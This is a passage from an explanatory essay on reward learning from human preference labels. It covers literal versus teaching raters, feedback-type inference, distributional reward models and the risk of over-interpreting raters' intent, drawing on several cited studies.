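People also compare the mushrooms feature by feature, for example by saying which one has the better color. Training minimizes a weighted average of two losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features, and equal weights worked best.

The researchers first tried this with simulated people who answered perfectly. Each mushroom had six features, each with three possible values, and one, three or all six features affected its worth. The full system learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than standard preference learning. Using only the swaps or only the feature comparisons also helped, but less. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as one would expect, since each answer then allows more swaps.

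A second test used real people's written descriptions of the flights they wanted. For each description, GPT-4 listed which of eight features were relevant, such as price, airline and number of stops. The full system again beat standard preference learning on average across 20 sets of preferences.

Then 36 Prolific workers, 12 for each type of question, answered 30 mushroom questions each. The results agreed with the simulation. Peng and colleagues report that describing the important features did not take significantly longer than plain comparison, but that comparing every feature took significantly longer. With 12 people per group, however, the study would have about a two in three chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation.

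The researchers gave the workers a table of what each feature was worth and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the workers weren't expressing their own tastes. They knew exactly which features counted, whereas a rater comparing two essays may not know why she likes one better.

A rater can also leave a feature unmentioned because it mattered less than something else. Suppose the rater who values accuracy and brevity picks the long answer about sunlight and explains that it is more accurate. The system would create a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, and record that she prefers the short accurate answer. This new label is correct. But she has now preferred the accurate answer once when it was long and once when it was short, so a linear reward model fitted to the two labels gives length a weight of zero and misses her preference for brevity. Peng and colleagues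 limit this risk somewhat by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so that they don't assume an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere.

The flight descriptions came from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), and that paper's own system is closer to the derivation above. In its game, one player had secret preferences and described the best of three flights to a partner, who had to choose flights in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. A player who wrote "i like the cheap jetblue flight" might have been expressing a lasting taste for JetBlue or just identifying one flight on the screen. The system models the speaker as having a mixture of these two purposes and infers her preferences from what she wrote.

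The model, an equal mixture of two simpler versions, picked the best flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time. The version that assumed speakers only wanted to point to a flight reached 52.8%, and the one that assumed they only described their preferences reached 57.8%. Guessing would give 33%. Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so messages from less skillful players would probably be harder to interpret. Choosing the better of the two simpler versions for each message, with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, so the equal mixture often inferred the wrong purpose for a message.

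### Reading the choice of feedback type

People can also reveal something by choosing *how* to give feedback. If someone switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path, she presumably thought that no correction would help. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback, with probability

P(type i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × the expected reward of using type i)

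and then chooses within that type by the usual formula. The overall probability of her feedback is the product of the two. The parameter β₀ measures how good she is at picking the right type. At 0 she picks a type at random, and a learner gains nothing from noticing which one she used.

In this invented example, a robot is heading for a goal worth 1, and its path crosses lava. The learner assigns equal probability to two possibilities: crossing lava reduces the reward by 3, or it has no effect. Every available correction also crosses the lava, so continuing and correcting are both worth −2 if lava is harmful and 1 if it isn't, while switching the robot off is worth 0. All rationality parameters are 1.

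| | Lava is harmful | Lava is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the off switch over corrections | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| With the off switch in hand, she presses it | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Given the press, a learner that ignores the first row assigns a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77, to lava being harmful. A learner that uses both rows assigns 0.87.

Jeon and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the sensible response. In another, correcting the robot was better, and a person who didn't switch it off showed that she cared about reaching the goal. In both layouts, the learner that considered the type of feedback ruled out more wrong reward functions and chose better paths in new grids. Its advantage grew with β₀. The simulated people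 followed the same two-stage formula that the learner used to interpret them. When people instead pick a type of feedback at random, this learner can do worse than one that ignores the type.

Chatbot users make a similar choice when they can press thumbs-down, ask for another answer or write a comment. A user who explains what is wrong with an answer may think it is worth repairing, whereas one who only presses thumbs-down may have given up on it. But writing a comment also takes much longer than pressing a button. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula could include the person's effort, and for chatbots it would probably have to. Otherwise, a learner would infer that users who skipped the comment to save effort had given up on the answer.

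### The distance to chatbot labels

Neither system attempts what the sunlight example does, which is to infer from a choice between two texts that the rater was trying to teach. They also had much easier material:

| | Peng and colleagues | Meta-choice | Chatbot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A choice, plus what mattered | An off switch or a correction | A choice, sometimes with its strength |
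| Items | Mushrooms with 6 features, flights with 8 | Paths with 2 features | Texts with no agreed list of features |
| Source of the preferences | Researchers assigned them | Researchers simulated them | The rater or her employer |
| Reward model | Linear | Linear | A language model |

The linearity of the reward models matters because color then adds the same amount to every mushroom, so swapping colors between two mushrooms has a predictable effect. But detail in an answer may be helpful in a medical explanation and tiresome in a greeting, so the effect of swapping it is harder to predict. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swaps could be difficult with text and give toxicity as an example. A language model could rewrite two answers to exchange their lengths, but it would probably also change their tone and content, and the system would still attach the original label to the rewritten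 pair.

The mushroom system looks easier to adapt of the two, because some datasets already include raters' explanations of their labels. But Wu's swapped answers showed how unreliable such explanations can be even about what they mention, so a developer should be careful about inferring anything from what they leave out.

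## Fitting such a model to large preference datasets

No published pragmatic reward model seems to have been trained on language-model preference labels at scale, although a short search could have missed one. The mushroom and flight system by Peng and colleagues, which used a linear model with at most eight features, comes closest. The word "pragmatic" can also mislead anyone looking for such work. For example, *KARMA* (2026) trains a reward model on interaction signals from Reddit so that a language model's replies suit the social setting, but it doesn't model what a Reddit user was trying to achieve by reacting to a post.

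There are two obstacles to fitting a pragmatic reward model to chatbot preference labels. A neural reward model doesn't track the beliefs that the teaching rater's formula depends on, and it is often impossible to tell from the labels whether a rater was teaching.

### The missing belief

To predict a teaching rater's label, the developer needs to know how likely the learner thought label A was beforehand, which means averaging over every reward function the learner considers possible. The sunlight example had only two. Peng and colleagues' simulated mushrooms had six features, each with a weight of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, reward functions. A computer can easily list that many, but 30 such features would give about 10²¹. A neural reward model has millions or billions of weights, and training finds only one setting for them, so the developer ends up with a single reward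 function and no others to average over.

If the developer could estimate the average some other way, the rest would be simple. Call the expected lead m, so that m = ln(P(A)/P(B)). The loss for label A would be

−ln σ(α × (r(A) − r(B) − m)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

With m = 0 and α = 1, this is the standard loss, so the developer could keep the usual training program and just subtract one number for each pair.

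The formula for a strategic rater has no such shortcut, because it depends on what the policy would write after training on each possible label. Calculating this exactly would take two training runs per pair, one for each possible label, or 320,000 runs for a dataset of 160,000 pairs.

### Cheaper substitutes

A developer could estimate m with a small ensemble of reward models, a short list of named features, or an extra variable for each rater. The costs below are my own rough estimates.

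| Substitute | Data it needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models | The usual labels | Five models to train, all of which score every pair |
| Eight named features | A score for every answer on every feature | One language-model call per answer, then 390,625 possible weightings per label |
| A variable for each rater | Rater identifiers and dozens of labels per rater | A few numbers per rater, plus an estimate of m |

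The five models in an ensemble would each train on a different sample of the labels. Suppose they assign label A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.75, so m is 1.10, as in the sunlight example. If all five assign 0.75, m is still 1.10, but the formula predicts a 50% chance of label A, as it does whenever the learner is already certain. Models that start from the same language model and see mostly the same labels may well agree this closely.

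Updating the ensemble by Bayes' rule can reduce it to a single hypothesis again. If one model gives each label a probability 0.1% higher than the others do, it will be about 10⁶⁹ times as probable as any of them after 160,000 labels. The developer can avoid this by always weighting the five models equally. This breaks Bayes' rule, but may be closer to what a rater imagines the learner believes, since she can only guess at its beliefs from the answers she sees.

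Named features make the calculation exact only when the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Peng and colleagues point out that people don't always judge this way. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) interprets a teacher's comments with two simple rules instead of modeling beliefs. If the teacher mentions a feature without praising or criticizing it, the system treats it as something she likes. The system also gradually reduces the weight of any feature she doesn't mention. These rules take little computation, but they depend on which features the teacher mentions, and a bare preference label doesn't mention any.

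The variable for each rater could be a number w measuring how much she teaches. The log-odds of her picking A would then be r(A) − r(B) − w × m. A rater with w = 0 is literal, and one with w = 1 is a teaching rater with α = 1. If the developer already knew that a rater favors A by 0.4, about 26 labels on such pairs would be enough to distinguish a literal rater, who picks A 60% of the time, from a teaching rater, who picks it a third of the time. But the developer has to learn her values from the same labels, and a rater who picks A a third of the time may be literal and prefer short answers.

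### Two explanations for the same labels

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons determine the best policy if raters are literal, see everything relevant and make errors at a known rate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of the rater *identifiable* if unlimited labels on every possible pair would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one.

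This guarantee no longer holds once raters may be either literal or teaching. If a rater picks A a third of the time, a literal rater prefers the short answer by 0.69, while a teaching rater prefers the long one by about 0.4. Even a million more labels on this pair would not show which kind of rater produced them, because they would only confirm that the share is one third.

Labels on other pairs may not help either. Suppose the rater is reacting to an existing reward model with scores s, so that the lead she thinks the learner expects is s(A) − s(B). Her log-odds of picking A, again with α = 1, are

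(r(A) − s(A)) − (r(B) − s(B))

A literal rater whose true reward was r − s would choose the same way on every pair. A neural reward model flexible enough to learn r can probably learn r − s too, and it will fit the labels equally well.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result about raters who overlook things. In that model, the log-odds of a choice are η + β × Δ, where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful reader would see, β is how much attention the rater pays, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the more confident answer. Any rewards a developer assumes will fit the labels perfectly under some set of defaults, so the developer can't determine which rewards are right by using a larger model or collecting more labels of the same kind.

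The teaching formula has the same form, with −α × m acting as the default, but Xing doesn't discuss teaching. A teaching rater's m is also more limited than a default, because it has to match what she thinks the learner expects. A developer who could estimate m and α independently could subtract the effect.

Preference data can reveal some departures from the standard formula. Under that formula, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C, with leads measured in log-odds. Xing checked this with 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke the rule, a statistically significant excess over the 2.5% expected by chance. The practical effect was tiny, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also came from many people and prompts,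 and pooling them can break the rule by itself.

This check can't detect the teaching rater in the example, because r − s is a score for each answer and so obeys the rule. Xing makes the same point about a steady preference for concise answers, which passes the check even when it isn't part of the reward the developer wants to learn.

### What would tell them apart

According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), nobody can infer a person's reward function from her behavior without an assumption about how she makes decisions, and watching her do many different tasks may not help. A developer therefore needs such an assumption, and also a change that would affect a rater who is trying to teach but not one who answers literally.

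One such change is to tell some raters, truthfully, that their labels will go only to researchers. If a rater with no model to teach returns to her own judgment, the teaching rater now picks the long answer 60% of the time, while the literal rater who likes short answers still picks it a third of the time. About 51 independent labels per group would be enough to detect a difference this large, though the real difference would probably be much smaller.

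A change in the current policy could also separate them. Suppose raters learn that the model has become less wordy, and they take this to mean that the learner now believes people value brevity. A teaching rater who values brevity then has less reason to pick the short answer:

| Learner's belief that raters value brevity | Teaching rater picks the long answer | Literal rater picks the long answer |
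|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 33% |

The developer would have to show the old pairs again, because a new policy writes new answers and a rater might choose differently between those for ordinary reasons. Using new raters each time would also be safer, in case old habits carry over.

Finally, the developer could let raters give other kinds of feedback, such as edits. A rater who can delete the padding from the long answer has less need to pick the short one to make her point. If she is literal, her edits and her labels should imply roughly the same values, whereas a teaching rater's labels would exaggerate her dislike of length. The developer has to record which options were on the screen, because in the formula used by Jeon and colleagues, feedback is a choice from a known set.

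However, different kinds of feedback can lead to different results even when nobody is teaching. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control tasks, such as walking and merging into traffic. They derived ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions from the same true reward, then trained a separate reward model on each. Feedback based on descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. A gap between a rater's edits and her labels is therefore only weak evidence of teaching until the developer knows how large a gap to expect from literal raters.

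Response times might also help a little. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice didn't. That information could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that a rater struggles to see, but nobody seems to know whether raters slow down when they deliberately pick the worse answer.

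Few public datasets seem to contain the information these comparisons require. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as containing conversations, each with two possible final replies and a label. The dataset separates helpfulness labels from harmlessness labels, so a developer knows which criterion applied. But the description doesn't mention rater identifiers, response times, what raters knew about the training, or records of the current policy and the other feedback options. PRISM and PluriHarms do link scores to individual people.

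Giving a reward model more input fields can also hurt the language model trained with it. In *KARMA*, adding metadata improved the reward model's test results but made the language model worse.

### Estimating a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs none of these fields. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and a wide range suggests that something the model can't see is affecting the labels. One version learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

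−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that raters will choose A 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, the prediction falls to 64%. But a lead of only 0.25 with spreads of 0.5 also gives 64%, so a single pair isn't enough to tell disagreement from a near-tie. The model has to compare each answer with many others. A second, categorical version divides the scale into fixed steps and estimates a probability for each. Both versions need little more compute than a standard reward model, since only the final layer has to produce more numbers.

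Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF by mixing the two kinds of labels and hiding which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. In the version with means and spreads, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, r² was also lowest for the mixture, at 0.41, but it was 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone. A developer can therefore learn little from an r² of 0.53 without comparing it with the same version's r² on labels that share one criterion.

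The researchers then used *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe answer with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. For a cautious ranking, they compared the first percentiles of the answers' scores instead of the means, which penalizes answers whose scores vary widely. One prompt, for example, asks for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer has the higher mean because it is helpful, but the two kinds of labels pull its score in opposite directions, which widens its range and lowers its first percentile.

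| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
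| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model made about half as many of these mistakes as the standard model but was slightly less accurate on ordinary prompts. The improvement comes entirely from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they ranked answers by mean. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so the percentages don't measure how often a chatbot would give harmful answers.

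A developer can use the spread to find answers to review, but can't tell from it why raters differ. Twenty strategic raters who always pick the short answer would produce the same spread as twenty who sincerely prefer short answers. If all raters mark down long answers to correct a wordy model, they agree with one another, so the method flags little. Cautious ranking may give strategic raters more power, because a small group could lower an answer's score by creating disagreement about it.

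### Language models as interpreters

Some researchers now have a language model interpret users' reactions before another model learns from them. These reactions are words and actions rather than preference labels. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with a small model that shopped for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a second small model, the interpreter, had accepted. The interpreter read the user's request and reaction but never saw the purchase. The shopping model began with a score of about 13 out of 100, and reached 62 when it trained on the true outcomes instead of the interpreter's judgments.

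The first interpreter did moderately well with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more lifelike, and the second interpreter scored politeness as approval. One user whose shopping had failed wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the interpreter gave this the top score. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night of training on such errors, and the shopping model nearly stopped buying.

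The third interpreter first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict at all. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, while the second misread 15.8%. Four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had accepted only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the model trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

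Good interpretation also can't supply information the user lacks. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and many sincerely thanked it after it had failed. About 80% of the conversations the interpreter accepted were failures. Over a month, the success rate of the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. It fell to 13% even in runs that trained only on true successes, so misplaced thanks may explain only part of the drop.

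All these users were simulated, and none was trying to influence the training. The third interpreter's instructions also included an example almost identical to the farewell that the second had misinterpreted, which makes the third's improvement look less impressive.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used one language model to find where users criticized an answer in real conversations, and another to judge whether each criticism should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For instance, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal need. The second model kept 47.9% of the criticisms, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

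The researchers then asked models to revise the criticized answers with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of revisions that addressed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But a language model scored the revisions, and its scores agreed only weakly with a human's on a sample of real conversations. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted the errors, and comments also improved the revisions there.

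They next looked at cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked another language model which revision was better. In the real conversations, it picked the fixed version 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small one's. It could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the unfixed version the rest of the time. The researchers didn't train any model on the feedback, but their result suggests a danger in letting a language model decide which labels make sense. The model might discard labels from raters who noticed something it had missed, along with those from teaching raters who picked the worse answer on purpose.

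## The risk of reading intent that is not there

A learner that looks for a purpose behind every label will sometimes infer one the rater never had. This mistake, called *over-interpretation*, can make the learner perform worse than if it had taken the label literally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that already knows pavement is allowed and watches a person walk to learn whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person who just wants to reach her destination is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, whereas a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

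Suppose the robot is undecided about whether grass is forbidden and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, it puts the chance that grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If it assumes that she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If she was only walking and grass is allowed, the robot that assumes she is teaching will still be certain that it is forbidden.

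### The literal learner's better worst case

Milli and Dragan treat the human and the learner as players in a game with a shared payoff. The payoff could be the accuracy of the learner's conclusion, or the reward it goes on to earn. Write U(human, learner) for the payoff of each pairing. They prove that every such game has the same ranking:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

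The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to a teaching human, so no other learner does better with her, including the literal one.
2. The teaching human chose her behavior to improve on literal behavior when the learner is literal, so the literal learner does at least as well with her as with a literal human.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal human, so the pragmatic learner can't do better with that human.

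A pragmatic learner with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal learner with a teaching human.

The proof assumes little about the human. She can teach clumsily, as long as she helps the literal learner at least as much as a literal human would. The proof assumes much more about the learner, which must make the best possible use of the data it receives, given a correct model of the human it expects. A neural reward model only approximates such a learner.

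Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer, and in the worst case it clearly is. The literal learner does worst with a literal human, and according to the third step of the ranking, the pragmatic learner does no better with that human. But the ranking doesn't determine which learner a developer should choose for a particular workforce. If most raters teach, the first step favors the pragmatic learner.

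### Scoring the four pairings

In the example with two answers about sunlight, the learner has to decide whether a rater values only accuracy or also brevity. One way to score the learner is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis, then average the result over the two hypotheses and the labels the rater might give. A learner that was always certain of the truth would score 0, and one that ignored the label would score ln(0.5), or −0.693.

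When rater and learner are both literal, for instance, the score is

½ × (0.9 × ln 0.6 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 × ln 0.4 + 0.4 × ln 0.8) = −0.630

| Rater | Learner | Score | Gain over ignoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | −0.603 | 0.090 |
| Teaching | Literal | −0.620 | 0.073 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.630 | 0.063 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | −0.648 | 0.045 |

The order matches the theorem. A learner that over-interprets a literal rater loses 28% of what it could have learned from her label, while a learner that takes a teaching rater literally loses 19%. In absolute terms the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.018 and 0.017. The pragmatic learner would therefore do better than the literal one in this example if more than about 51% of raters were teaching.

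Both mistakes grow when the learner pools many labels. Suppose 100 literal raters value accuracy and brevity, so about 60 of them pick the long answer. The pragmatic learner predicts 75 such labels if raters value only accuracy and 33 if they value both. It therefore gives odds of about 12,000 to 1 that the raters don't care about brevity. For the 100 teaching raters described earlier, the literal learner made the reverse mistake at odds of only 70 to 1.

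Pooling can also break the second step of the proof. If 100 raters each teach as though theirs were the only label, they can mislead a literal learner that 100 literal raters would have informed correctly. Their teaching is then no improvement on literal labeling, so the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem doesn't cover strategic raters either, because they don't share the learner's payoff. One such rater campaigns for brevity regardless of her own values. When her agenda has strength k = 1, a literal learner scores −0.656 with her, worse than any pairing in the table. The pragmatic learner does better, scoring −0.615, even though it wrongly models her as teaching. At k = 3 the literal learner scores −0.787, worse than if it ignored her labels. The theorem therefore doesn't justify taking labels literally when a developer suspects that raters are campaigning.

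### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, had collected from 60 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers moved through small grids toward a goal worth 10 points. Each grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight reward functions possible. The workers knew which function applied and earned two cents per point.

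One group earned points only for their own moves. People in the other group learned that someone else would watch their path and then play in a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to the bonus of the person they had watched. People in this second group were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly to show that they were safe.

Two learners then estimated the reward function from each path. The literal learner assumed that people were trying to score points and sometimes made mistakes. The pragmatic learner used the model of teaching in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and Cushman, 2018), in which a person also values every step that raises a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan used the settings that best matched these people's behavior.

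As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal learner did with the teaching group. But contrary to the theorem, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the teaching group, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic learner may therefore be no worse than the literal one with people who are trying to teach, but it had no detectable advantage with them, even though it was designed for that situation.

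Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the teaching model describes. That model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the literal group. If 30 of the 60 people were asked to teach, 70.0% is 21 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

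Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people teach. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still more accurate than the literal one, so the real people must also have differed from the teaching model in some other way, and the researchers don't know how.

The workers may have been solving a different problem from the one the teaching model describes. They believed they were teaching another person, who would probably recognize a loop as a signal, but the model assumes they were teaching a literal learner. A rater who pictures the learner as a thoughtful reader, when it is a curve-fitting program, would depart from the teaching model in the same way.

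None of these people were labeling answers. A teacher showing a path through a grid can add a detour that makes sense only as a signal, but a rater choosing between two answers might pick either one just to report her opinion. A single label therefore gives the learner less evidence of teaching, so over-interpretation may be harder to notice. The researchers could also count mistakes because they knew the true reward function, whereas a developer has no ground truth for what a rater values.

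### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the learner a more accurate model of people, but the learner still inferred the reward function no more accurately than the pragmatic learner had. In this model, each move follows the teaching formula with some probability and the literal formula otherwise. For the whole teaching group, the best probability was 0.5. Even a mixture with 1% of one formula predicted the moves far better than either formula alone, presumably because a pure formula assigns almost no probability to a few of the moves people made.

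They constructed a small counterexample to show how this can happen. It works equally well with labels. Suppose raters can pick the long answer, declare a tie or pick the short answer. Two models agree that a rater who values only accuracy picks the long answer two thirds of the time and declares a tie otherwise. They disagree about raters who also value brevity:

| | Long | Tie | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
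| Choices by raters who value only accuracy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choices by raters who also value brevity | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1's prediction for the brevity raters | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's prediction for the brevity raters | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the brevity raters' choices exactly, and it makes the nine choices together four times as probable as Model 2 does. But under either model, the learner attributes each long or short pick to one kind of rater with certainty, so only the three ties are ambiguous.

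If the learner considers the two kinds of rater equally common, Model 1 leaves it undecided after every tie, since it predicts ties equally often from both. The probability it gives to the truth in all three cases is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under Model 2, a tie is twice as likely to come from a brevity rater, and the probability is (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. Model 2 predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 2.)

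Bayes' rule explains the gap. How well a model predicts choices from values is the product of how well it infers values from choices and how well it predicts the overall mix of choices. Model 1 is 4.7 times as good at predicting the mix but only 0.84 times as good at inferring values, so it is about 4 times as good at predicting choices from values.

The example isn't quite a fair test of Model 1, because the data contain twice as many choices from brevity raters as from the others. If the learner accounted for this, Model 1 would infer better, by 0.148 to 0.128. But the general point doesn't depend on the imbalance, since a model could correctly predict that 80% of labels are ties without capturing anything about what the other 20% mean.

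A pragmatic reward model may predict new labels more accurately only because it has learned that raters tend to click the answer on the left. Its accuracy doesn't show that it captures what they value.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving models of people. They prove that in problems with continuous actions, however close the assumed model is to real behavior, one can construct a human for whom the learner infers a badly wrong reward. But this human has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

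They then prove that under milder conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2/c) × the average gap between true and assumed behavior

The gap is the average amount by which the true model gives people's choices a higher log probability than the assumed model does, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising that reward further can't make the action more attractive. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. The teaching rater's formula seems to behave this way if the lead she expects is fixed, since a higher reward for A always makes label A more likely.

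Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad. The players tended to crash before reaching pads off to one side, because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the learner's model of them from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. As this model became more realistic, the learner inferred the pad's location more accurately.

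This is consistent with Milli and Dragan. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, which can fall even when the error itself rises. In the spacecraft study, the learner's assumptions also moved directly toward the behavior that generated the data, so they improved in every respect at once. A developer who refines a model of raters, by contrast, gets some things right and others wrong, and can't tell which of them matter for inference. The spacecraft data, like the grid paths, were also demonstrations.

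### The case for reading labels pragmatically

If raters do teach, a literal learner misses part of what they communicate. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), simulated listeners interpreted messages about sets of images. When the speaker expected a pragmatic listener, a pragmatic listener understood the messages significantly better than a literal one did. Both kinds of listener did better when the speaker expected a literal listener, because that speaker used more words. A literal learner can therefore get some of the benefit of communication. Ho and colleagues likewise found that even standard algorithms, which don't account for teaching, learn more from people who are trying to teach.

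Evidence from real people's messages is mixed. Sumers and colleagues tested pragmatic learners and a literal one on advice about mushrooms. The pragmatic learners did better overall, but nearly all of the gain came from instructions. Pragmatic reading raised the average later reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 1".

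The loss came from over-interpretation. The pragmatic learner assumed that guides would exaggerate whenever that would help the tourist, so when a guide said spots were worth 1, it treated other values as quite plausible, even though the guides had almost always told the truth. The gain on instructions also looks less relevant to preference labels than its size suggests, because the literal learner treated an instruction as an order and inferred nothing from it about other mushrooms, whereas a literal reward model already generalizes from every label.

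In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, people taught several learners live through written comments, and the "pragmatic" learner beat the "literal" one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). The pragmatic learner adds only two simple rules about what teachers mention, so the result supports modest assumptions about teachers more than it supports the full formula.

The literal assumption also causes errors when people are neither choosing literally nor trying to teach. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with known biases and compared a learner that modeled the bias with one that assumed ordinary noisy choice. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for the only reward she could see. A learner that assumed she could see both rewards would infer that the one she chose wasn't worth much less than the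 other. A rater who reads only the first paragraph of each answer could mislead a literal reward model in the same way.

### Developers' wishes and raters' votes

Over-interpretation isn't always accidental, because a developer who chooses how to model raters also influences what their labels are taken to mean. Bare labels leave plenty of room for this influence. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model receives a single signal that doesn't show which of them decided the choice.

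Suppose 48 of 100 raters pick a long answer and 52 pick a short one. Read literally, the labels put the long answer 0.08 behind in log-odds. A developer who likes thorough answers could decide that the raters are teaching and that they expected the learner to favor the long answer by 1.10. The same labels then put the long answer 1.02 ahead. Any expected lead above 0.08 reverses the ranking, and no one can disprove the developer's assumption from the labels. A developer could make this assumption in good faith, since people who believe that users want detail will find it natural to think that raters who chose the short answer were only correcting an excess.

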